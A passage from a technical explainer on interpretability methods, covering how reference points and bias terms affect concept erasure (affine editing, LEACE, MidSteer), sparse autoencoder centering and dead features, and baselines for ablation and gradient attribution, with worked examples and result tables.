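A newly trained probe can adjust its bias term to any constant, but the weights and bias terms in the rest of the network are fixed. If activations vary around their class mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, a second coordinate of 2 is typical of text without the concept, and 0 is two standard deviations lower.

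Zero can be a good choice by luck. With class means of (5, 0) and (5, 4), the two projections would be identical. With class means of (5, 20) and (5, 24), projecting to zero would move the average activation by 22, more than five times the gap between the classes. Tuomi's experiment showed an extreme case in a real model, Phi-2, where zero is an abnormal value along the mean direction.

### Affine concept editing

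Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose an edit that makes the reference point explicit. They write an activation v as

v = v₀ + (the part of v − v₀ perpendicular to r) + αr

Here v₀ is the reference point, r is the concept's direction, and α = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖² is the amount of the concept in the activation v, relative to v₀. This amount is an affine function of v and is zero at v₀. If v₀ is the origin, α is linear in v, and setting it to zero is ordinary projection onto the subspace orthogonal to r.

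To set the amount to a chosen level a, they remove the component of v along r, written proj(v), and add back a fixed one:

v′ = v − proj(v) + α₀r + ar

The term α₀r is the component of the reference point along r, which is the only part of the reference point that matters. This leaves two unknowns, α₀ and the length of r. Marshall and colleagues determine both by requiring the edited activations to average μ₋, the mean without the concept, when a is 0, and μ₊, the mean with it, when a is 1. Comparing components along r gives

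α₀r = proj(μ₋) and α₀r + r = proj(μ₊)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives r = proj(μ₊ − μ₋). Since r is parallel to μ₊ − μ₋, the projection changes nothing, so r is exactly the difference in means. The full edit, called affine concept editing, is

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(μ₋) + a(μ₊ − μ₋)

In the example, setting the concept's level moves (4, 5) to (4, 2) for a level of 0, to (4, 4) for 0.5 and to (4, 6) for 1. The original second coordinate doesn't affect the result. If a researcher instead projects to zero and then adds the class difference, the result is (4, 4), only halfway between the classes.

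Marshall and colleagues tested the method on refusal in ten language models. In one recurrent model, projecting to zero made the text incoherent, while the affine version did not. This shows that the constant can matter, but one model is little evidence of how often it does.

### Which edits erase a concept, and which changes least

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out in *LEACE* exactly when an edit hides a concept from linear probes. They count a concept as hidden if no linear probe, whatever its bias term, can predict it better than a constant guess under any convex loss function, including the one used in logistic regression.

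They prove that an edit meets this standard if and only if it makes the class means equal. Equal means are enough because every linear probe then gives both classes the same average score. For a convex loss, the probe's average loss on each class is at least the loss at that average score, so always guessing that score does at least as well.

For an affine edit that turns h into Ph + b, the class means become Pμ₊ + b and Pμ₋ + b. They are equal when

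P(μ₊ − μ₋) = 0

The constant b cancels, so it doesn't affect whether the concept is linearly readable, but it does affect how far the edit moves the activations. Belrose and colleagues show that the average squared change is the sum of a term that depends only on P and the squared distance between the old and new overall means. The best b is therefore μ − Pμ, which keeps the overall mean μ unchanged and makes the second term zero.

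The method named in the paper's title, least-squares concept erasure, also chooses P to make the change as small as possible. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean and whiten the result, which means rescaling it so that activations vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the component along the whitened class difference.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract this component from the original activation.

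Whitening lets the method use correlations between features to erase a concept with a smaller change. In an example from the paper, the first coordinate and the label are each 1 or −1 at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. Setting the second coordinate to zero erases the label with an average squared change of 2. Setting it equal to the first coordinate, which is unrelated to the label, erases the label just as well with an average squared change of 1.

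In the example with class means (5, 2) and (5, 6), suppose the classes are equally common and the coordinates are uncorrelated. LEACE then sets the second coordinate to its average, 4. If the standard deviation within each class is 1, the average squared change is 5, compared with 9 for setting the coordinate to the lower class mean of 2 and 21 for setting it to zero.

Setting the second coordinate to the overall mean, 4, makes the smallest change, but the result may be unnatural because most activations have a second coordinate near 2 or 6. The overall mean is still a reasonable choice for measuring how much a network depends on a concept, but the lower class mean is probably better for making the network behave as if the concept were absent.

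Belrose and colleagues tested the method by erasing linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. They compared it with an earlier method called spectral attribute removal (SAL) and with removing random directions. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token using only overall token frequencies.

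| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL did much more damage, although both methods erase the same linear information. This fits the idea that the constant matters, because SAL has no bias term and therefore sets the erased component to zero. But SAL also ignores correlations between features, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The random directions can't separate them either, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions contains almost none of the mean offset.

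LEACE made Pythia 12B perform worse than the frequency baseline, which suggests that it damaged more than part-of-speech information. In early trials, it also made the activations at some layers so large that the models' outputs were no longer valid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection.

### Moving one class onto the other

Erasing a concept makes two classes alike but doesn't control which one they end up resembling. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, warn that erasing toxicity could make a model write more toxic text, because the model can't distinguish it from other text. They instead look for the smallest affine edit that changes only one class's activations and gives them the same mean as the other class's.

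Adding μ₋ − μ₊ to every activation in the class with the concept moves the class mean from μ₊ to μ₋ with the smallest possible average squared change. As in the squared-error theorem for steering vectors, the average squared change is the squared length of the average change plus the variance of the change. The average change must be μ₋ − μ₊, and moving every activation by the same amount makes the variance zero. In the example, (4, 5) has the concept and moves to (4, 1). Unlike a projection, this translation preserves the differences between activations within the class.

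The proof applies only if the edit leaves the other class unchanged. Translating every activation by the same vector would keep the means 4 apart. The edit therefore requires knowing the class of each activation. For gender in biographies, Singh and colleagues predicted the class with a small neural network that was 96.8% accurate. For toxicity in generated text, they assigned each activation to the class with the nearer mean.

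Their second edit also matches the covariance. For a single coordinate y, it is

y′ = μ₋ + (σ₋ / σ₊)(y − μ₊)

where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations with and without the concept. If these are 2 and 1, a value of 5 is half a standard deviation below its class mean of 6. The edit moves it to 1.5, half a standard deviation below 2. With many coordinates, a matrix M replaces the ratio:

M = Σ₊^(−1/2) (Σ₊^(1/2) Σ₋ Σ₊^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₊^(−1/2)

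Here Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The rescaling has to be around the class mean, because rescaling around zero would also stretch or shrink the mean offset.

Singh and colleagues tested both edits on short biographies, using a classifier that predicts which of 28 professions a person has. For each profession, they measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier identifies it correctly, then took the root mean square of these gaps across all professions.

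| Model | No edit | LEACE | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Matching the means worked about as well as LEACE, as expected, since both edits equalize the class means. Matching the covariances too reduced the gap further in every model, and classification accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. Much of the bias left after matching the means must therefore have come from differences that no linear probe can detect.

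The pattern was similar when GPT-2 Large generated text. Matching the means reduced the share of toxic completions from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariances too reduced it to 9%. The text became less predictable to a larger model, a sign of lower fluency. The best method that needed extra training reduced the toxic share to 2%.

### When projection through zero is exact

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that ordinary projection is a special case of LEACE. It is the best possible eraser if the activations have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, meaning that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. With a zero mean there is no constant to add back, and with an identity covariance the whitening does nothing. What remains is

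h′ = h − (h · s)s

where s is the class difference scaled to length one. These conditions are stricter than necessary. It is enough for the mean to have no component along s and for s to lie along a principal component of the activations. Real activations often fail even these weaker conditions, given how large the mean offset can be and how unevenly activations vary.

Gaintseva and colleagues also study switching one concept for another. A simple way is to subtract the activation's component along s twice, which reflects that component around zero. In the running example, this moves (4, 5) to (4, −5) and the class means to (5, −2) and (5, −6), so neither class mean ends up where the other was. Reflecting around the overall mean instead moves (4, 5) to (4, 3) and swaps the class means exactly. LEACE-Switch, one of the two methods they propose, reflects around the mean after whitening.

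A reflection works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer, their other method, works in one direction. It requires the edited activations to have the same covariance with the source label as the original activations had with the target label. If the two concepts are equally common and the activations are already white, this gives

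h′ = h + k(t − s), with k = s · (h − μ) / ‖s‖²

In this formula, s is the source concept's mean minus the overall mean, and t is the target's mean minus the overall mean. Suppose the overall mean is (5, 5), horses average (8, 5) and motorcycles average (5, 8). A horse at (8, 5) has k = 1 and moves to (5, 8). A motorcycle at (5, 8) has k = 0 and stays where it is.

They tested this on SDXL, an image generator. They estimated the covariance of the activations from 50,000 prompts and each concept from 1,000 prompts. The scores in the table measure how well the images match the words "horse" and "motorcycle". The last column shows how much the edit changed images of cows, which it should not have affected.

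| Method | Horse prompts: horse / motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse / motorcycle | Change in cow images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.0 / 49.1 | 51.8 / 70.7 | – |
| Reflection through zero | 52.1 / 69.5 | 68.3 / 52.9 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 / 68.8 | 67.6 / 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 / 68.7 | 51.9 / 70.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles alone. Between the two reflections, correcting for the mean and covariance made no real difference to the switch, but it reduced side effects on images of cows, pigs and dogs and slightly increased them on images of legislators. As with SAL, the two corrections were applied together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

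Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat and violence to peace in SDXL. The table shows their results at a strength of 5.

| Method | Llama: toxicity | Llama: helpfulness | Llama: unrelated concepts preserved | SDXL: violence | SDXL: peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| Reflection through zero | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 | 20.8 | 96.5 |
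| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 | 28.2 | 54.5 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 | 6.0 | 94.0 |

In Llama, reflecting through zero damaged unrelated concepts and didn't reduce toxicity, while LEACE-Switch did little damage to them and reduced toxicity slightly. But in SDXL, the uncorrected reflection through zero did better than LEACE-Switch on both violence and peace, so the corrections don't always help. MidSteer reduced toxicity and violence the most, but it didn't make Llama more helpful.

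Comparing the methods at equal strengths may also favor MidSteer. In the horse example, MidSteer moves a horse's activation twice as far as LEACE-Switch does at the same strength. But Gaintseva and colleagues also compared a range of strengths on three pairs of concrete concepts, and MidSteer still had the best balance between switching the concept and preserving others.

### Why erasure may not control behavior

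More exact erasure doesn't necessarily give better control. When Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE as part of their edit in preliminary experiments, it did not make steering more consistent and often made it worse. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes at the edited layer, on the data used to fit the eraser. A network's later layers are nonlinear and can use information that no linear probe could find.

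Suppose a coordinate is 3 or 5 without a concept and 1 or 7 with it. Both classes average 4, so linear erasure has nothing to remove. A hidden unit that subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with zero outputs 2 for the value 7 and 0 for the others. Its average output is 0 without the concept and 1 with it, so the class means differ in the next layer.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an image model to classify birds in pictures where the background, land or water, always matched the type of bird. During training, they used LEACE to erase the background from a middle layer. A newly fitted linear probe for the background at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within the next two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The activations for land and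 water had the same mean at the erased layer but still varied in different directions.

Training may have encouraged this recovery in *Shaping & Monitoring Models*, because the background helped the model with its task. But *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) also reports a recovery, after using LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out an object looks. After one attention module, a linear probe could read the measure nearly as well as without the erasure, so the remaining activations still contained enough information to reconstruct it.

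*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to hide a concept from nonlinear probes by matching the whole distributions of the classes instead of only their means. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover, but presumably removes other information too. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

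Erasure can also fail for linear probes if a concept is correlated with something the network needs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chest X-rays used to diagnose a collapsed lung. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, and a hospital might want to share activations that reveal the diagnosis but not the tube.

Suppose the first coordinate, x₁, is 4 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for others, and the second, x₂, is 1 for patients with a tube and 0 for others. If 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of patients without one have a collapsed lung, the difference between the two groups' means is (2.4, 1). Erasing this direction leaves only the combination −x₁ + 2.4x₂.

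| Patient | Remaining score |
|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | −1.6 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | −4 |
| Healthy lung, tube | 2.4 |
| Healthy lung, no tube | 0 |

The average score is −0.8 for patients both with and without a tube, so the erasure succeeded by LEACE's definition. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score 2.4 higher. The erasure has also damaged the information about the diagnosis.

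He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If an edit makes the means with and without a tube equal within each diagnosis, the overall means still differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here π₁ and π₀ are the shares of patients with a collapsed lung among those with and without a tube, and m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations for a collapsed and a healthy lung. If the tube and the diagnosis are associated, this expression is zero only if the edit has also removed the linear difference between diagnoses. A researcher therefore has to choose whether to equalize the means over the whole population or within each group. Laurito and colleagues did something similar to the second when they normalized within clusters.

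Across 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models, He et al. found that information within groups remained after LEACE in every model. On the X-rays, tubes were still detectable after erasure among patients with the same diagnosis. A test over all patients missed this because the probe detected tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have, which made the erasure look successful. A version of LEACE that equalizes means within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy.

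The same problem may explain an earlier result by Belrose and colleagues on biographies. Erasing gender from BERT's activations reduced the gender gap of an existing profession classifier from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158. On the same kind of data, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that after most erasure methods, gender could still be read from the activations among people with the same profession.

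Weakening a concept without removing it doesn't hide it from a new probe. Halving every activation's distance from the lower class mean moves (4, 5) to (4, 3.5) and halves the gap between the class means, but a probe with weights twice as large recovers the original scores. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes this point about conceptors, which shrink some directions without deleting them. Weakening a concept can still change the network's behavior, because the network's own weights stay fixed.

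Removing a concept completely can damage others that overlap with it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the exact loss for two features whose directions have a cosine of ρ. Projecting out one feature shortens the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, which is 80% for a cosine of 0.6 but only 31% for 0.95. A different linear edit can preserve the second feature exactly, but it has to stretch some directions by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or 3.2 for a cosine of 0.95. This would also amplify any noise in those directions.

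## The bias vector in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns directions from unlabeled activations, whereas probes and erasure methods start from a concept the researcher has chosen. The autoencoder usually learns several times as many directions as an activation has coordinates. It adds these directions to a bias vector, a reference point that training can move. The position of the bias vector affects which directions the autoencoder learns, and a bad starting position can leave most of them unused.

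### A reference point that training can move

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design, which has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The encoder subtracts the bias vector b from the activation h and computes a score for each learned direction, or feature. Each score works like a linear probe, with one row of W as its weights and one entry of c as its bias term. The function σ replaces negative scores with zero, giving the features' strengths z₁, z₂ and so on. The decoder starts at b and adds each direction dᵢ multiplied by its strength. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most strengths at zero. Some versions keep them at zero by penalizing the sum of the strengths, and TopK versions by keeping only the k highest scores,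 such as the top 64 of 8,192.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the bias vector b the "centering term". If b is (3, 3) and the learned directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (4, 3) has strengths of 1 and 0 along those directions, so only the first feature is needed to represent it. If b is zero, the strengths are 4 and 3, so both features are needed.

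Yao and colleagues showed that the biases can absorb a shift of all activations, so a suitable b exists for any offset. Training may not find this b, though, and without it the decoder can reproduce the offset only with features that are active on almost every input.

### A cone with the bias at its tip

Strengths can't be negative, so the decoder can only move outward from b along its learned directions. The points it can reach form a cone with its tip at b. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same cone without the bias, so its tip is at zero. Moving the tip changes which directions the autoencoder needs.

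Suppose eight activations form a cross centered on (3, 3), with two on each of its four arms, at distances of 1 and 2 from the center. If the decoder bias is (3, 3), the autoencoder can reconstruct all eight with four feature directions, using only one for each activation. If the bias is zero, using one feature per activation takes eight directions, because no two activations lie in the same direction from zero. The autoencoder could also use just (1, 0) and (0, 1), but then both features would be active on every input and neither would describe an arm of the cross.

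In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives the best bias vector b for sparse autoencoders that penalize the sum of the direction strengths. With enough directions, the autoencoder can represent each activation using a single direction that points from b to that activation, with a strength equal to the distance between them. The penalty then depends on the total distance from b to all the activations, so the best b is their geometric median, the point that minimizes this total. The mean instead minimizes the total squared distance. The geometric median is exactly optimal only when the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly.

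In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Suppose five activations have the values 2, 2, 2, 5 and 9. If the bias is at their median, 2, the autoencoder can reconstruct them all using one feature that points upward, with a total strength of 10. If the bias is at their mean, 4, it needs two features pointing in opposite directions, and the total strength is 12. If the values were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the autoencoder would need two opposite features even with the bias at the median, 5.

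In 2025 Sun and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions and are active on 10 to 50% of inputs. The pairs disappear if the autoencoder allows features to have negative strengths. They may arise because, as Dorrell shows, a single quantity should split into such a pair if it differs from its lowest value on more than half of inputs. A researcher who interprets the two features separately may therefore be describing two ends of one quantity.

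The geometric median also lies near the majority when most activations are close together. If 60% of activations lie at one point, the median is exactly that point. An autoencoder trained on 60% prose and 40% code might therefore place its bias vector near typical prose and learn a feature for code but none for prose, even if the network represents both.

### Why an offset leaves features dead

Researchers call a feature dead if it never activates. Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with the same settings on many models. Almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The team traced the difference to the mean offset.

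When training starts, b and c are zero, and each feature's encoder weights w are a random vector of length one. If μ is the mean activation, the feature's score is

w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ)

The first term is a constant shift, and the second is a signal that depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate has a shift of 10 and is active on every input. A feature with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10. Its signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so practically no input raises its score above zero.

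The share of features that start out like this follows in three steps:

1. Across features, the shifts are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.
2. Across inputs, a feature's signal is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d, where the vector σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate.
3. Among N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, and C is 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. A feature is dead if its shift is too negative for this signal to overcome.

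The factor √d cancels, which leaves

share of dead features = Φ(−C/γ), with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and γ is the size of the mean relative to the size of the variation.

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature also has to rank among the top k on at least one input. If the offset is large, the features with the largest shifts fill the top k on every input. The share of features that never reach the top k is about Φ(t − C/γ), where t is 2.42 for the top 64 of 8,192. This approximation works well only for γ above about 3. The table also gives the average cosine similarity between activations, which is γ²/(1 + γ²) if all activations have the same length.

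| γ | Average cosine | Score never positive | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001% | – |
| 5 | 0.96 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 0.996 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 0.999 | 46% | 99% |

The share of features with permanently negative scores can't exceed 50%, because half of all random features have a positive shift. Ethayarajh found an average cosine of 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2. This corresponds to a γ of about 1.2, at which fewer than one feature in 1,000 would have a permanently negative score. An offset can therefore account for most of the cosine similarity and still leave few features with permanently negative scores.

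### Tests on language, image and protein models

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of dead features at the start of training in 454 combinations of model and layer, drawn from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features with permanently negative scores and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k. In artificial data, where the researchers set γ, it was 1. The formula overestimates the number of dead features in layers where extreme signals are more common than in a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution.

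Starting b at the center of the activations removes the shift. This reduced dead features at the start of training from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Because only the offset changed, this result is better evidence than the correlations that the offset causes dead features. The benefit lasted through training. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end without centering. An additional training objective meant to revive dead features reduced this to 25%, and centering reduced it to almost none.

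The centered autoencoders also learned more useful features. The table shows how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one feature that detected them well in ESM3.

| Features in the autoencoder | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Dead features were a much smaller problem in language models. Before training, about a third of features were dead at one layer of GPT-2 and two thirds at one layer of ModernBERT. Training revived them, and Simon and colleagues could produce autoencoders without dead features for every language model they trained on. But these were small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT families, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading systems.

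### Why a trainable bias is too slow

A dead feature doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training doesn't adjust its weights. If its score is always negative, only a change in the shared vector b can raise it. In principle, training could revive dead features by moving b to the mean. When Simon and colleagues held b fixed, these features never recovered.

In artificial data with γ up to 5, b covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 training steps. With a γ of 20 it covered about 90% in 2 million steps, and with a γ of 30 or more only 50 to 70%. One reason is that b must move the whole distance in small steps, while the active features can reproduce the mean with tiny changes to their weights, because those weights multiply a large input. Once they do, little error remains to push b toward the mean. In an experiment with a γ of 20, b reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000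 steps when only b was trained, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

Features with positive scores that never reach the top k recover sooner, usually within 200,000 steps, because the features ranked above them become weaker. At high γ, however, the same process pushes the scores of many other features below zero. The additional training objective keeps some features from falling below zero at moderate γ but doesn't make b move faster.

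The absolute distance of the mean from the origin also affects how quickly dead features recover. One layer of ESM3 and one of AlphaFold3 both had a γ of about 15, and about 98% of features started out dead in both. The mean was about 500 units from the origin in ESM3 and 80,000 in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of features were still dead in ESM3 and 98% in AlphaFold3. Dividing all activations by a constant should therefore speed up recovery, although it leaves γ and the initial number of dead features unchanged.

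### When the mean is a poor center

A few extreme activations can pull the mean away from where most activations lie. Suppose 99 activations are at (3, 3) and one is at (1003, 3). Their mean is (13, 3), so subtracting it moves the 99 ordinary activations to (−10, 0), farther from zero than before. The geometric median stays at (3, 3), because an outlier's pull on it doesn't grow with distance.

Simon and colleagues found that the mean and the geometric median nearly coincided in 15 of the 19 models. In the other four, a small number of tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. The table shows the share of features that were dead at the start of training in each model, at the layer where the choice of center mattered most.

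| Model | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of these models, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing.

The usual way to find the geometric median is Weiszfeld's algorithm, which starts at the mean and repeatedly computes a weighted average, weighting each activation by one divided by its distance from the current estimate. *Breaking the Block* (2025) uses it to set the starting bias for autoencoders trained on instruction-following language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also starts the bias at the geometric median, so the practice is older than this explanation of why it helps. Dorrell gives a separate reason to prefer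 the geometric median, but it applies to autoencoders that penalize the sum of the strengths. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, so the reason to use the geometric median for them is its resistance to outliers.

### Problems that centering leaves in

Centering moves the cloud of activations without changing its shape. In Evo1, a DNA model, 4 of 4,096 principal components contain 99% of the variation, and features that don't line up with them rarely reach the top k. Centering reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Whitening the activations reduced the initial share to zero, but it also makes errors in every direction count equally, including directions in which the activations barely vary. Early layers of four other models still had 21 to 26% dead features after centering. Features can also die during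 training if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high.

An autoencoder with few dead features can still be untrustworthy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters, in which a few coordinates take extreme values at certain tokens. Even after centering, 70 to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers lies along one principal component. An autoencoder can therefore get an excellent reconstruction score by capturing little besides that component. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the top component unexplained.

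The top component also makes the features unreliable. A decoder can produce the displacement (2, 0) with the direction (1, 0) at a strength of 2, or with (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at a strength of 1.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Nothing in TopK training favors either solution, so different training runs produce different features. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run. A penalty on the sum of the strengths favors the single direction, which has a total strength of 2 instead of 2.5. Adding such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 6% to 95%.

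In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problem came from the first token of each text. Leaving it out reduced the top component's share of the variation from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so Delisle and Tan recommend removing that component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction.

### Training on differences instead

Another option is to avoid choosing a center. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the differences between the activations for pairs of texts. Suppose the offset is (10, 0, 0), a change from English to French adds (0, 1, 0), and a change from male to female adds (0, 0, 1). The offset cancels, so the difference from "king" to "reine" is (0, 1, 1). The encoder has no step that removes negative scores, so one feature can represent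 a change in either direction, and the restriction to a cone no longer applies.

The pairs don't have to differ in only one concept. Joshi and colleagues prove that the autoencoder with the fewest active features recovers the direction of each concept that varies within the pairs, under these conditions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts. An added constant would make no difference, because it cancels.
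- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than coordinates.
- For any two of these concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second. If French texts were always more formal than their English partners, the method couldn't separate language from formality.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The last condition is easy to violate. Suppose a third of the pairs change only language, a third change only gender and a third change both, always by exactly one unit. The correct directions use one, one and two features for the three kinds of pair. The directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) use one, two and one, which is the same total, so counting active features can't distinguish the two sets. If the sizes of the changes varied, a pair that changed both concepts would usually need two features with either set, and the correct directions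 would use fewer features in total.

Even when all the conditions hold, the method can't find concepts that never change within a pair. It also doesn't determine the order, scale or sign of the features, so a researcher still has to work out what each one means. Differences also don't reveal the absolute level of a concept, so the autoencoder can show that one text is more French than another, but not where "no French" lies in activation space.

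The sparse shift autoencoder has a bias vector, although the proof treats the encoder and decoder as purely linear. If every pair went from English to French, the bias could account for the average difference without any features, just as centered PCA removes the shared difference between contrast pairs. Randomizing the order of the texts in each pair would prevent this.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how strongly the learned features correlated with the true concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. The ordinary autoencoder is GemmaScope, which its developers trained on a large general dataset.

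| Pairs | Shift autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words in two correlated language pairs | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The shift autoencoder had a large advantage over the ordinary one only for the correlated languages. On the small model Pythia-70M, it did worse on sycophancy, scoring 0.43 against the ordinary autoencoder's 0.49. The two designs also differ in their training data, their sparsity constraint and whether they allow negative strengths, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from canceling the offset.

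## Baselines in ablation and gradient attribution

A direction or feature that researchers find in a network may have almost no effect on the network's output. To measure how much a part of the network matters, researchers compare its actual value with a baseline, and the result depends on which baseline they choose. Ablation replaces the part's value with the baseline and runs the network again, while gradient attribution uses gradients to estimate the effect of that replacement.

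Suppose a network outputs y = 2a + 3b + 1, with inputs a = 4 and b = 1, so y is 12. Relative to a baseline of (0, 0), where y would be 1, a contributes 2 × 4 = 8 and b contributes 3 × 1 = 3. Relative to a baseline of (3, 1), where y would be 10, a contributes 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 and b contributes 0. Both attributions are correct, but they explain different changes in y, from 1 to 12 and from 10 to 12.

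### Gradients as a shortcut for ablation

In this example, each contribution is a slope times the distance from the baseline. For any smooth function f, the same product is a first-order estimate of the effect of replacing the actual value x with the baseline x′:

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ (gradient of f at x) · (x − x′)

Multiplying the gradient by the raw activation therefore estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero.

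Estimating ablation effects with gradients takes much less computation than measuring them directly. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLPs, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons. Ablating every neuron separately would take one run per neuron for each text, whereas a single gradient computation estimates the effect of ablating each one.

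The estimate gets worse as the baseline moves away from the actual value. If f is a² and a is 4, the slope is 8. For a baseline of 3, the estimate is 8 and the true change is 7. For a baseline of 0, the estimate is 32 and the true change is 16. The estimate can also miss an effect entirely. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, the slope at a = 4 is zero, and so is the estimate. Setting a to 0 would still lower the output from 1 to 0.

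### Five values to put in a component's place

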